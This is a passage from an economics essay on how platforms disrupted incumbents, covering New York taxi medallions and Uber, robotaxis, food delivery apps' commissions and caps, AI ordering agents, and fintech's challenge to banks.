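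Medallion prices fell even further than trips. The average price fell from a peak of $1.32 million in 2014 to a low of $79,106 in May 2021, according to *In Depth with Daus* in the trade magazine Chauffeur Driven, which uses the commission's sales data. Medallions now sell for around $100,000, according to *NYC's taxi union teams with Uber, hedge fund to demand healthcare* (Nessen and Khalifeh, 2026). All the medallions together were worth about $14 billion at 2013 prices and are worth about $1.4 billion at today's price.

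Uber was not responsible for all of this. Rosenthal's *New York Times* investigation found that banks and private lenders had written risky loans to drivers and encouraged them to refinance often, and that some industry leaders had deliberately overpaid for medallions to push prices up. A medallion cost $200,000 in 2002. At that price, all medallions together would have been worth about $2.7 billion, so most of the $14 billion had appeared in about a decade and might have disappeared even without a new competitor. But medallions now sell for half of their 2002 price, despite more than 20 years of inflation, which suggests that competition also did lasting damage. At the end of 2024, owners had 3,885 medallions in storage, 29% of the total, so the legal limit on taxis, which had made medallions valuable, no longer restricts how many taxis operate.

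The losses depended heavily on when an owner had bought. Anyone who sold in 2013 kept the gain, and the city had recently auctioned 200 medallions for an average of $1.13 million each. Drivers who had borrowed to buy near the peak ended up owing far more than their medallions were worth. Khalifeh (2026) recalls in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty* that at least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018 as prices fell.

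The city eventually paid lenders to accept part of the loss. New York Focus' *'I Don't See No Future'* (2024) describes the main scheme, in which a lender cut each loan to $200,000 and the city contributed $30,000 towards it. By the end of 2024, lenders had forgiven $473 million for 2,042 owners under the city's relief programmes, an average of $232,000 each, and the city had spent about $66 million on grants. Hundreds of other drivers got no relief because their lenders would not take part. Lenders foreclosed on 368 medallions in 2024. MarbleGate, a hedge fund, now owns more than 2,000.

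### Why app drivers could carry more passengers

A taxi driver earns nothing while looking for a passenger, so a service that shortens the search can lower fares, raise drivers' pay or both. *Disruptive Change in the Taxi Business* (Cramer and Krueger, 2016) compared how much of the time taxi drivers and drivers for UberX, Uber's standard low-cost service, had a passenger in the car. Records for taxis existed in only five cities. The paper used the share of working hours spent with a passenger in three of them, and the share of miles driven with a passenger in the other two.

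In Boston, taxi drivers had a passenger 32% of the time and UberX drivers about 46%, which is 44% higher. In San Francisco, the share was 41% higher for UberX drivers. In Los Angeles, taxis carried a passenger for 40.7% of their miles and UberX cars for 64.2%, and in Seattle the UberX share was 41% higher. In New York, the difference was only 5% or less. Cramer and Krueger suggest that drivers and passengers in such a dense city find each other quickly without an app.

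The two sets of figures come from different years, mostly 2013 and 2014 for taxis and 2015 for Uber. This should have favoured the taxis, which faced less competition in the earlier years. Uber's staff supplied the Uber figures, and Krueger had previously co-written a paper that Uber commissioned. The cause of the difference is uncertain. Better matching, Uber's larger number of cars and its flexible prices could all contribute, as could rules that stopped taxis from picking up passengers outside their home city. Long taxi shifts do not seem to be the reason, since UberX drivers who worked at least seven hours a day were just as busy as the others.

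Across the five cities, the average UberX advantage was 38%. Cramer and Krueger calculate that UberX drivers could charge 28% less than taxis and still take the same fares per hour. This leaves out Uber's commission. Suppose a taxi driver takes $30 an hour in fares. An UberX driver charging the same rates would take $41.40, or about $31 after a 25% commission. If rates were also 28% lower, the driver would be left with $22.50. The efficiency gain is large enough to cover Uber's commission or a 28% rate cut, but not both.

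However, taxi drivers without a medallion also had to pay, to lease a taxi. In New York in 2013, a lease cost the equivalent of about $10 to $12 an hour, so a driver who took $30 in fares in an hour kept around $19 before fuel. Uber's commission in effect replaced the payment to the medallion's owner, but the lease covered the car, which an Uber driver has to provide.

### Riders gained first, and Uber's shareholders later

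Cheaper and quicker rides mostly benefited passengers. Economists call such a benefit consumer surplus, the difference between the most someone would have paid and the price. It is hard to measure because sellers rarely learn what their customers would have paid. Uber has unusually good data on this because its "surge" prices rise when there are too few drivers, and it records who looks at a price and then declines.

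Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, relied on how Uber rounds surge prices. The software calculates a multiplier to many decimal places but shows riders only one. At 1.249 the rider sees 1.2 times the normal price, while at 1.251 the rider sees 1.3 times. Conditions on the street are practically identical, so once the researchers have allowed for a small change in waiting time, any difference in how many riders accept must come from the price. They repeated this comparison at each rounding point, using nearly 50 million sessions from early 2015 in Chicago, Los Angeles, New York and San Francisco.

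Riders were not very sensitive to price. A 10% price increase typically reduced requests by 4% to 6%, so many of those who paid the normal price would have paid much more. Riders' estimated surplus was $2.9 billion a year in the four cities, or $1.57 for each dollar of normal-price fares. Extended to the whole country, it was $6.8 billion. If Uber kept 25% of fares, riders in the four cities gained more than six times as much as Uber took in revenue.

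Two of the paper's five authors worked for Uber, but the bigger reason for caution is that the estimate measures what riders would lose if Uber stopped working for a day. If Uber had never existed, other companies might have built similar apps, and cities might have allowed more taxis. *Demand and Consumer Surplus in the On-demand Economy* (Lam and Liu, 2017) used a model of New York in which people could switch to taxis or public transport, and found a gain of 72 cents per dollar spent, less than half the other paper's estimate. It also found larger gains at places and times that other transport had served badly. Even 72 cents is nearly three times a 25% commission, and Uber still had to pay its own costs out of that commission.

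Drivers' results were more mixed. When Uber entered American cities, hourly earnings fell for taxi drivers who worked for a wage, while business incomes rose for self-employed drivers. In New York, Hines puts the median pay of full-time app drivers in 2025 at about $61 an hour before expenses, up from $46 in 2019. For full-time yellow-taxi drivers it was around $60, up from $50. Consumer prices rose by roughly a quarter in those years, so app drivers came out slightly ahead of inflation and taxi drivers slightly behind. Expenses take a large part of both figures. Khalifeh reports the commission's finding that the average yellow-taxi driver takes home between $40,000 and $58,000 a year before tax.

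The app drivers' raise is also due in large part to the city, which introduced minimum pay for them in 2019. To get around the rules, the companies sometimes locked drivers out of the apps, and some drivers reported losing nearly half their income, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026). The commission added protections against lockouts in 2025.

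For most of this period, Uber's investors were paying for some of what riders and drivers received. Uber's accumulated losses were about $33 billion by the end of 2022. That total includes food delivery and declines in the value of its stakes in other companies, so the share that paid for cheap rides is unknown. Uber made its first annual operating profit in 2023, about $1.1 billion. In 2025 its operating profit was about $5.6 billion on revenue of $52 billion, and at that rate, earning back the accumulated losses would take about six years. In 2016, riders were capturing nearly all of the value and Uber was losing money, but it was also building the customer base that later made it profitable.

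### Where taxis held on

Comparing New York's yellow and green taxis shows how much density mattered. The city planned to issue 18,000 green-taxi permits, which let drivers pick up hails in the areas outside central Manhattan that few yellow taxis served. Fewer people hail taxis in those areas, and a driver may have to go a long way to find a passenger. Green taxis peaked at 57,637 trips a day in May 2015. In February 2026 they made 1,304 a day, almost 98% fewer (Staten Islander, 2026), and only 522 were still working. Yellow taxis also lost most of their trips, but the right to pick up hails in Manhattan kept some value.

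Outside New York, medallions can sell for very little. The Philadelphia Parking Authority's *Applications Completed in September 2025* (2025) lists five that sold for $15,000 each.

A city's power over Uber depended partly on which government regulated ride-hailing. New York's commission regulates every kind of hired car, so it could set drivers' pay and limit the number of app-based cars. It has withheld most new licences for those cars since 2018. In California, cities regulate taxis but a state commission regulates ride-hailing, so Los Angeles could not impose a similar limit. New York's restrictions came after the apps had overtaken taxis, and they may now help Uber and Lyft, because a new ride-hailing company would have to recruit mainly from the drivers of cars that are already licensed. The number of licensed app-based and other booked cars fell from 120,126 in August 2019 to 103,618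 in February 2026.

New York's taxis have become one of Uber's suppliers. Uber passes some of its ride requests to two taxi apps, Curb and Arro, which offer them to yellow-taxi drivers. In one recent month it forwarded over 800,000 requests from Manhattan. If all of these had become rides, they would have made up about a fifth of the city's taxi trips. The arrangement probably explains part of the taxis' growth in 2025. Manhattan's new congestion charge may explain another part, because it adds $0.75 to a taxi trip and $1.50 to an app trip.

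Forwarding brings taxi drivers more work, and it lets Uber encourage its own drivers to stay in the other boroughs. It also lets Uber influence how busy taxis are without owning a medallion. After years of criticising Uber, the taxi drivers' union joined the company and MarbleGate in October 2026 to ask the state for a drivers' health fund.

### Uber as the incumbent

Uber now has a position like the one taxi owners once had, and its challengers are robotaxi companies, whose software drives the car. The largest in the United States is Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In September 2026 Waymo opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing its service to 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State data show that it completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, a record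 for the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Uber and Lyft together make about 13 times that many trips a day in New York City alone.

Robotaxis may already be affecting drivers. *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026) describes data from the analytics company Gridwise showing that ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived. This does not prove that Waymo was the cause, since demand and the number of drivers could have changed for other reasons.

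Waymo both competes and partners with Uber. Passengers order its cars through Uber in Austin and Atlanta, but through Waymo's own app in its largest markets. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites Bloomberg's estimates that Waymo has more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles, 500 in Phoenix, 300 in Austin and 200 in Atlanta. The cities with usable figures have about 3,600 cars in total, so passengers order roughly one in seven through Uber.

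How Uber and a robotaxi company divide the profit from a ride will depend on how much each needs the other. Suppose a passenger pays $20 for a ride that costs the robotaxi company $10 to provide, which leaves $10 to divide. If the robotaxi company could make a $6 profit on each ride through its own app, it will refuse any deal with Uber that leaves it with less, and the two can bargain only over the remaining $4. If several companies have equally good driving software and none has its own customers, Uber can make them compete until they accept little more than their costs. Uber would then keep most of the $10, unless a rival app forced it to lower the fare.

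The case for Uber rests on its existing riders and on how much demand varies over the day. A robotaxi company that buys enough cars for Friday night has many of them idle on Tuesday morning, whereas Uber's drivers bring their own cars when prices rise and go home when prices fall. A mixed network could keep robotaxis busy all day and use human drivers for the peaks. More nearby requests should also reduce the distance cars travel empty. According to Hubbard, Waymo's cars in California drive nearly half their miles without a passenger. In Cramer and Krueger's data, UberX cars in Los Angeles drove 36% of their miles empty and taxis 59%. The definitions may not match exactly, but Waymo appears to lack some of the efficiency that gave Uber its advantage over taxis.

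The case for Waymo is that riders can install another app in a minute, as taxi passengers did when they switched to Uber, but few companies can build a car that drives itself safely. Waymo has been trying to win its own customers. In June 2026 it launched a $29.99 monthly subscription with priority matching, free cancellations and 10% credits (Popa, 2026, *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders*). Waymo offered the subscription by invitation in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, its three largest markets, where it does not need Uber to find passengers.

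Waymo's choices so far suggest that it expects to do better without an intermediary where it has enough cars, and Uber's position looks weaker than its current profits imply. Uber's position could improve if several other companies catch up with Waymo's driving software, because Uber could then choose among them. In either case, human drivers have much less bargaining power, because robotaxis don't need drivers.

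## Food delivery apps and restaurants

Food delivery apps took over many of the orders that restaurants used to receive by phone or at the counter, but restaurants still cook the food. An app such as DoorDash or Uber Eats shows the menus, takes the payment and usually sends a courier. Unlike taxi owners, restaurants could therefore keep their customers and still lose most of the profit on each meal.

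### How the apps earn money

Just Eat in Britain and Grubhub in the United States began by passing orders to restaurants that had their own drivers. Deliveroo, DoorDash and Uber Eats supplied couriers, so they could also list restaurants that had never delivered. Supplying couriers costs more, and the apps charge a higher commission for it.

According to *Fee Optimality in a Two-Sided Market* (Sullivan, 2025), the customer pays the menu price plus the app's fees. The restaurant receives the menu price minus the commission, and the app receives the commission and the fees, from which it pays the courier. The leading American apps advertised a commission of 30% for full service in 2021, though large chains may have negotiated less. *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling* (2026) lists rates from 8% to 30% for 2021 and 2022, depending on the app and the service.

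At the start of 2020, the apps earned $6 to $8 an order from commissions and another $4 to $5 from customer fees. Sullivan estimates that DoorDash's cost to fulfil an order, mostly courier pay, averaged $9.62 in 2021, which left about $3.45 for marketing, engineers and profit.

The apps also sell advertising, mainly by letting restaurants pay to appear higher in the results. This is probably the most profitable part of the business, since an advertisement needs no courier. But DoorDash does not publish its advertising revenue (Rijo 2026, *DoorDash net income gains 91% to $466m in a record quarter*). For a restaurant, advertising works like a higher commission. If a restaurant pays a 25% commission and spends $2 on advertising for each $40 order, it pays the app 30% of the order in total.

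### When an app order is worth having

Suppose a restaurant sells a $40 meal with $12 of ingredients. If the customer orders directly, the restaurant has $28 left for rent, wages and profit. If the order comes through an app with a 25% commission, the app takes $10 and the restaurant has $18 left.

The restaurant is $18 better off from this order if the customer would otherwise have cooked at home, but $10 worse off if the customer would have ordered by phone. It breaks even when 10/28, or about 36%, of its app orders are ones it would not otherwise have received.

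| Terms on the app | An extra order leaves | A diverted order costs | Share of extra orders needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% commission | $22 | $6 | 21% |
| 25% commission | $18 | $10 | 36% |
| 30% commission | $16 | $12 | 43% |
| 30% commission, menu price 21% higher | $21.88 | $6.12 | 22% |

The last row matters because restaurants can charge more on the apps than at the counter. Sullivan found that in places with a 30% commission, menu prices on DoorDash were about 21% higher than for direct orders. The customer then pays much of the commission. The example leaves out the costs of cooking and packaging. If those add $8 to each order, the share needed at a 25% commission rises from 36% to 50%.

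### How many orders are extra

Sullivan combined Americans' restaurant receipts, mostly from 2021, with data on fees and on which restaurants had joined each app, and built a model of how customers choose. He estimates that if the apps disappeared, about 60% of their orders would become direct, so about 40% are extra, barely above the 36% in the example. At a 25% commission, restaurants would gain an average of $1.20 per app order, and at 30% they would lose $0.80.

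Restaurants actually do better than that because of higher menu prices. Sullivan estimates that restaurants without a commission cap made $7.29 on an average direct order and $6.41 on an app order, after the commission and every other cost that rises with the number of meals. A restaurant therefore lost only $0.88 when a customer used an app instead of ordering directly, and it broke even if about 12% of its app orders were ones it would not otherwise have received. That is before the monthly cost of being on DoorDash, which he puts at about $1,070 for tasks such as maintaining the menu and training staff.

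The 40% applies to restaurants as a group, not to any single restaurant. Without the apps, many of the customers who would have ordered directly would have chosen a different restaurant. An order that a pizzeria wins from the Thai restaurant next door is extra for the pizzeria but not for the industry. Each restaurant therefore has a good reason to join even if the group gains little, and one that stays off the apps may lose orders to those that joined. Competition on the apps is also intense. *COVID-19 and Digital Resilience* (2020) found that when the number of open restaurants serving a cuisine on Uber Eats rose by 10%, each one's orders fell by 5% to 6%.

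*On-Demand Delivery Platforms and Restaurant Sales* (Li and Wang, 2024) used phone location data and bank card records to measure restaurants' sales across channels. It found that restaurants gained overall, but fast-food chains gained four times as much as independents. The apps replaced some of the independents' own takeaway sales, while chains' own takeaway sales rose. Both groups also had more customers eating in, presumably because some people discovered a restaurant on an app and later visited it. That benefit disappeared during the pandemic, so Sullivan's data may understate what restaurants gain in normal times.

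Li and Wang suggest that independents gained less because the apps make prices easy to compare and hide much of what people pay extra for there, such as service and atmosphere. A customer who sees a $19 burger next to a $9 burger on a phone has mainly the photographs to judge whether the first is worth the extra money.

Platform Papers' *When Delivery Comes to Town* describes a less favourable result from data on all American restaurants. As the apps spread in an area, more restaurants closed, too few opened to replace them, and sales became concentrated in fewer restaurants. Total restaurant revenue did not rise. These results can be consistent with Li and Wang's findings if the restaurants that did well on the apps took sales from those that did not. They are harder to reconcile with Sullivan's estimate that 40% of orders are extra, although the extra orders may have added too little to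 total restaurant revenue to detect.

Landlords may have captured some of the gain. Liu (2025), in *Space and Cyberspace*, compared American areas that the apps entered at different times and found that the apps' arrival increased demand for retail space. Customers often gain too, especially when apps compete on price, but restaurants can end up paying for part of the discount. In China, a subsidy war among delivery platforms raised restaurants' average daily orders by 7% in the year to July 2025, but their daily income fell by 4%, so they had about 10% less income per order. The order and income figures come from a Fudan University study that Jin describes in *China's Food Delivery Subsidy War Erodes Merchants' Profits, Study Finds*.

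### What commission caps did

In April 2020, with dining rooms closed, San Francisco became the first American city to cap commissions, at 15%. By June 2021, more than 70 local governments representing about 60 million people had caps, most at 15%. On the $40 order, cutting the commission from 30% to 15% gives the restaurant $6 more if nothing else changes.

Sullivan compared areas that introduced caps with areas that did not, before and after the caps took effect. The caps raised DoorDash's customer fees by about 28% and Uber Eats' by about 7%. In Chicago, for example, DoorDash added a "Chicago Fee" of $2.50 an order. Orders through the apps fell by about 6% and direct orders rose by about 4.5%. Restaurants also joined more apps and lowered their menu prices on them, so the gap between app and direct prices shrank from 21% to 9%.

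Sullivan's model estimates that the cap's lower commission was initially worth $4.04 per app order to restaurants. This gain fell to $2.89 after higher customer fees reduced orders, to $2.28 after restaurants joined more apps, which added costs and competition, and to $0.92 after menu prices fell. Customers lost $3.00 per order from the higher fees but recovered most of it through wider choice and lower menu prices, ending $0.46 worse off. The apps lost more than restaurants gained. These figures assume, among other things, that the apps respond only by changing their fees.

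The apps may also have responded by steering customers toward chains. Li and Wang (2024), in *Regulating Powerful Platforms*, studied 14 cities and states that introduced caps between April and September 2020. They found that independent restaurants, which the caps were meant to help, lost orders and revenue, while chains gained both. These caps did not cover chains, so an app earned twice as much commission by sending a customer to a chain paying 30% as to an independent paying 15%. After the caps, the apps became less likely to recommend independents and more likely to recommend chains.

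This is a strong argument against caps that exempt chains, but a weaker one against caps in general, because an app has no such reason to prefer chains if every restaurant pays 15%. Li and Wang describe such exemptions as the norm, but by Sullivan's count only 19% of the caps introduced before 2022 excluded chains. Mandel and Fung (2026) say in *A Tale Of A Three-Sided Market* that New York's cap also reduced small businesses' orders and revenue. They write for the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank that opposes caps.

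### Domino's and the chains

Chains joined the apps with more bargaining power and better-known brands than independents had. McDonald's reported that over 70% of its delivery orders were additional to its restaurant and drive-through sales. If the company's figure is even roughly right, that share was well above every break-even share in the table.

Domino's went further and stayed off the big American apps for years. It had been delivering pizza since the 1960s, its stores had their own drivers, and it took most of its American orders through its own website and app, so it already had the complementary assets that other restaurants were renting from DoorDash. Its managers saw little reason to pay a commission on customers who already ordered from Domino's, or to let another company collect data on what they bought.

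This became harder to sustain after the pandemic. Domino's had trouble hiring drivers, its American delivery sales fell in 2022, and many people were in the habit of opening a delivery app before deciding what to eat. In July 2023 Domino's announced that it would list its menu on Uber Eats, and in 2025 it joined DoorDash. By the end of 2024, about 3% of Domino's American sales came through Uber Eats.

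Domino's still uses its own drivers for these orders, so it mainly pays the apps to find customers. Suppose it pays a 15% commission on the $40 order and $6 to its driver. A direct order leaves $22 and an app order $16, so Domino's makes more money with the apps if it would not otherwise have received more than 27% of its app orders. It also has a better chance than most restaurants of moving a customer to its own app next time, since it can offer loyalty points and deliver the order itself. An independent restaurant without drivers can move only customers who are willing to collect their food.

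Domino's kept its customers and its delivery business, but after holding out for several years, it began paying delivery apps for access to people it could no longer reach as cheaply on its own.

### The platforms that lost

Several of the early delivery platforms did much worse than the restaurants they served. Grubhub was the largest in the United States in the mid-2010s, but by the second quarter of 2021 it had only 13% of sales on the four leading apps, compared with 59% for DoorDash and 26% for Uber Eats. Grubhub had built a good business passing orders to restaurants that already delivered. DoorDash's couriers gave customers far more restaurants to choose from, particularly in suburbs where few places delivered anything except pizza and Chinese food.

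Just Eat Takeaway, a European delivery group, agreed in June 2020 to buy Grubhub for $7.3 billion. In January 2025 it completed the sale of Grubhub to Wonder, an American company that runs its own kitchens, for $650 million, including $500 million of debt, which was 91% less than the 2020 price. Just Eat Takeaway had paid in shares near the height of the pandemic boom, so Grubhub's former owners bore part of the loss if they kept those shares. Prosus, a Dutch technology investor, then bought Just Eat Takeaway for about €4.1 billion, much less than the group had agreed to pay for Grubhub alone.

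Deliveroo had couriers from the start but did not stay independent. It went public in 2021 at £3.90 a share, and DoorDash bought it in October 2025 for £1.80 a share, or £2.8 billion in total. Supplying couriers was probably necessary to succeed in this market, but it was not enough once larger rivals could spread their costs over more orders.

The consolidation continues. In October 2026 DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart, which delivers groceries, for about $17 billion, and expects to complete the purchase between the end of 2027 and mid-2028, according to secwatch.observer's *DoorDash Q3 revenue rises 34% to $4.6B* (2026). Competition regulators could block it.

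DoorDash, the winner, now makes money. Rijo reports that its net profit was $466 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 91% from a year earlier. It handled 993 million orders, so it earned about $0.47 on each. Its revenue was 13.6% of the value of orders on its marketplaces. That is much lower than a 30% commission because DoorDash deducts courier pay before reporting revenue, and because order values include taxes, tips and fees. Uber does not report a separate net profit for Uber Eats.

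DoorDash says that in 2025 merchants made nearly $75 billion in sales through its services and couriers earned over $20 billion. DoorDash's net profit was about $935 million, so after more than a decade, the largest platform in the industry keeps about one cent in profit for every dollar merchants sell through it. Merchants' sales are not comparable with that profit, because merchants still had to pay for food, staff and rent. Most of what restaurants pay in commission goes to couriers and the cost of running the service.

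### AI assistants that place orders

An AI assistant that orders food could come between delivery apps and their customers, as the apps came between restaurants and diners. If people let an assistant choose where to order, its owner controls which restaurants they see. The owner could make DoorDash and Uber Eats compete for each order, or send the order directly to the restaurant.

So far, very few people order through outside AI agents. In the week of Halloween 2026, these agents placed 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four Uber rides, out of 320 million orders and rides, according to *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That is fewer than two in a million. DoorDash's chief executive, Tony Xu, put its total from such agents at "maybe several hundred orders". Two of the best-known agents, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots, had been available only since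 September, and the apps' executives have an interest in telling investors that the threat is small. Still, even a hundredfold increase would not matter to either company.

One likely reason is that ordering is already quick. Uber says its typical customer needs 90 seconds to order from Uber Eats, so an assistant can't save much time. Lower prices could be a better selling point. *Yemek siparişinde yapay zekâ depremi! Dev platformların komisyon düzeni sarsılabilir* (Yurtalan, 2026) describes AI systems that send orders directly to restaurants, and reports a difference of about $14 between two platforms for the same meal. One example proves little, but a gap of that size is plausible. A 21% higher menu price adds $8.40 to a $40 meal, and customer fees of $4 to $5 bring the difference to about $13.

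The apps are also building their own assistants. DoorDash lets some American customers order by texting an AI agent, which searches local restaurants and fills a basket (The News International, *DoorDash now lets you order food by texting an AI agent*, 2026). Uber Eats can turn a photograph of a shopping list into a grocery order. Uber's chief executive says that baskets filled this way are about twice the average size, but people who photograph shopping lists were probably already planning a large order.

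Melody Koh, a venture investor, argues in *How the Agent Web Gets Built* that agents can bypass a platform when suppliers exist independently of it, customers can reach those suppliers through their own channels, and the technology can place orders reliably. Her firm has a stake in Gondola, a start-up that uses AI to book hotel rooms directly with the big chains, which meet all three conditions. The third condition is a problem for small businesses. OpenAI launched a checkout service inside ChatGPT in 2025 and withdrew it in March 2026, after trouble with inaccurate catalogues, sales tax and multi-item orders at independent retailers. Platforms can also go to court to stop agents. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that stopped an agent from the AI company Perplexity from shopping on its site. Perplexity has appealed.

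Restaurants meet the first condition easily, since most have operated without the apps or could. But when an assistant sends an order to a restaurant, someone still has to deliver the food. Sullivan found that restaurants delivered only 2.6% of what they sold directly between 2019 and 2021. Domino's could deliver an assistant's order with its own drivers. An independent restaurant would usually have to hire a courier for each order, and DoorDash already sells that service to merchants that take orders through their own websites. If assistants became popular, DoorDash might therefore keep the delivery work, on which it earns little, and lose much of its commission and advertising revenue.

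## Banks against fintech companies and AI

Large banks came through the 2010s in better shape than taxi owners or restaurants, although consultants had expected fintech companies to take much of their profit. A fintech company is a technology company that offers financial services, with or without a banking licence. McKinsey's 2015 review of global banking forecast that banks could lose up to 60% of their profit from consumer finance. The Straits Times (2016) reported that forecast and one from Citi, which expected American banks to employ 1.8 million people in 2025, about 40% fewer than at their peak. Finextra's *Banks face big profit loss to digitisation* (2017) reported McKinsey's warning that severe digital disruption could cut European banks' annual profits from $110 billion to $50 billion by 2020.

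American banks did not shrink like this. By the government's count, which is narrower than Citi's, banks with insured deposits employed about 2 million people in both 2015 and 2024. Their combined profit rose from $164 billion to $268 billion, or by roughly a quarter after inflation. JPMorgan Chase, the largest, earned $24 billion in 2015 and $57 billion in 2025. Higher interest rates explain some of this growth, since rates were near zero in 2015 and banks earn more on the same deposits when rates rise. European banks' profits fell steeply in 2020, mainly because of the pandemic, but soon recovered.

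Top banks also lost their leading positions less often in the 2010s than in the 1990s, as Bessen's displacement rates show. But fintech companies took a lot of business in some products, mostly those where a bank's usual advantages mattered least.

### What protects a bank

A bank's main advantage is cheap money. Suppose a customer keeps $10,000 in a current (checking) account that pays 0.1% interest and costs the bank $150 a year to run. Including the $10 of interest, the money costs the bank $160 a year. If the bank can earn 4% on it at almost no risk, it makes a profit of $240. A start-up that borrows $10,000 from investors at 6% pays $600 a year, so it has to save $440 somewhere else to offer the same loan at the same interest rate.

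Customers accept such a low rate partly because the American government insures each depositor for up to $250,000 at each bank, so few need to worry about whether their bank is sound. Only a licensed bank can offer insured deposits of its own. The licence also gives it direct access to payment systems, and a national bank can lend across the country under one set of interest-rate rules. In return, a bank must accept inspections and fund part of its lending with shareholders' capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Capital is expensive, but a bank with enough of it can keep lending when investors panic.

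A bank that receives a customer's salary and pays her bills can judge, before she applies for a loan, whether she can afford it. Most people also rarely move their main account. Since 2013, a British scheme has transferred customers' regular payments to a new bank within seven working days, yet only about a million accounts a year switch, in a country with more than 50 million adults. Paperwork therefore can't be the only reason people stay, and many probably never check whether another bank offers a better deal.

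### Mortgages

Banks lost the most ground in American mortgages. *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) found that the share of new home loans from shadow banks, which are lenders that do not take deposits, nearly doubled between 2007 and 2015. Slides from the FDIC, the agency that insures American deposits, show that fintech lenders made up about a third of the shadow banks' share.

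Cheap deposits matter little in this market because most lenders don't keep the loans. A shadow bank borrows money for a few weeks, often from a bank, to make a loan. It then sells the loan to investors with a guarantee from a government-backed body such as Fannie Mae, and uses the proceeds to make the next one.

To separate the effects of regulation and technology, Buchak and colleagues used four changes that had made lending harder for banks: higher capital requirements, stricter treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over old mortgages, and the closure of a relatively lenient regulator. Each change affected some places more than others, so they could compare local markets. Banks cut back where the new burdens were heaviest, and shadow banks filled part of the gap. In their model, regulation accounts for roughly 60% of the shadow banks' growth and technology for 30%.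 An earlier draft put the split at 55% and 35%, so the exact figures depend on modelling choices, but regulation explains much more of the growth than technology in both versions.

Fintech lenders won business even though they charged interest rates 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points higher than other lenders, or $420 to $480 more a year on a $300,000 loan. Borrowers apparently paid this for convenience. The largest fintech lender, Quicken Loans (now Rocket), was an established company rather than a start-up. It dates from 1985 and had been a mortgage lender for more than a decade before it began taking applications online.

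In *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), the same economists found that shadow banks replaced banks in loans that are easy to sell, but could do little where the lender has to keep the loan. Banks could also switch between keeping loans and selling them, depending on which paid better. An agent that processes applications cheaply would help a new lender most with loans that are easy to sell. Shadow banks already compete hard for those loans, and much of the saving would probably go to borrowers.

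### LendingClub becomes a bank

LendingClub, which opened in 2007, tried to make personal loans without being a bank. A borrower applied on its website, a small bank in Utah issued the loan, and LendingClub sold it to investors for a fee. The investors were mostly individuals at first, and later mostly funds and banks. LendingClub needed no deposits and little capital, because the investors bore the losses. When it went public in December 2014, its offering price valued it at $5.4 billion.

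The weakness of this design became obvious in May 2016, when LendingClub's founder resigned after an internal review found that the company had sold one investor $22 million of loans that did not meet the investor's conditions. The loans were less than 1% of a quarter's lending, but other investors stopped buying while they checked their own loans. LendingClub had no deposits to lend instead, as a bank would have had, and its lending fell from $2.75 billion in the first quarter to $1.96 billion in the second.

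In 2020 LendingClub agreed to buy Radius, an online bank in Boston, for $185 million, and closed its service for individual investors. Since completing the purchase in 2021, it has used deposits to fund some of its loans, which it keeps to earn the interest. It made a profit of $51 million in 2024, on assets of about $10.6 billion.

Fintech lenders as a group did take market share from banks in this market. The credit bureau TransUnion calculated that their share of American unsecured personal loans rose from 5% in 2013 to 38% in 2018, while banks' share fell from 40% to 28%. But SoFi, another large entrant, also bought a small bank, in 2022. Entrants with an easily copied invention, the online loan application, sought the scarce asset, deposits, as Teece's argument would predict.

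### Investment advice

Betterment and Wealthfront, the best-known "robo-advisers", started offering automated investment advice around 2010. Customers enter their goals and tolerance for risk, and the software buys a mix of low-cost funds and adjusts it as prices move. Both companies typically charged 0.25% of assets a year, or $125 on $50,000, while a human adviser often charged about 1%, or $500. In 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney forecast that American robo-advisers would manage about $2 trillion by 2020.

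Incumbents copied the product quickly. Schwab, a broker, launched a version with no advisory fee in March 2015. Two months later Vanguard, a fund manager, launched one that combined software and human advisers for a 0.30% fee. Vanguard's version held more than $100 billion by 2018, much of it from existing customers. By mid-2025, Wealthfront held about $88 billion and Betterment about $65 billion. Schwab held nearly $12 trillion in client assets at the end of that year.

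Schwab could waive the fee because it put part of each portfolio in cash at its own bank and earned interest on it. A start-up without a bank could not have matched the price this way. In 2022 Schwab paid $187 million to settle a regulator's charges that it had misled clients about how the cash would affect their returns. Being an incumbent did not guarantee success, and JPMorgan closed its robo-adviser in 2024 because it had done badly. Customers benefited whichever company they chose, since automated advice now costs a fraction of what advice used to cost.

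Wealthfront survived partly by changing what it sold. More than half of the money it held in 2025 was cash. It spread this cash across partner banks that paid a better rate than most current accounts.

### App-based banks that grew large

Three app-based banks are now too big to dismiss.

| Company | Founded | Customers | Profit | Deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nubank (2024) | 2013 | 114 million | $2.0 billion after tax | $29 billion |
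| Revolut (2024) | 2015 | 52 million | £1.1 billion before tax | £30 billion |
| Monzo (year to March 2025) | 2015 | 12 million | £60 million before tax | £17 billion |

The average Monzo customer keeps about £1,400 in the account, and the average Revolut customer less than £600. Many customers evidently use these apps for spending and keep their salary and savings at an older bank. Lloyds, one of Britain's largest banks, had about 29 times Monzo's deposits and earned about £6 billion before tax in 2024. Revolut earns much of its revenue from card payments, currency exchange and subscriptions, which need few deposits. Revolut applied for a British banking licence in 2021 and received a restricted one only in July 2024, although it had held a European licence, through Lithuania, since 2018.

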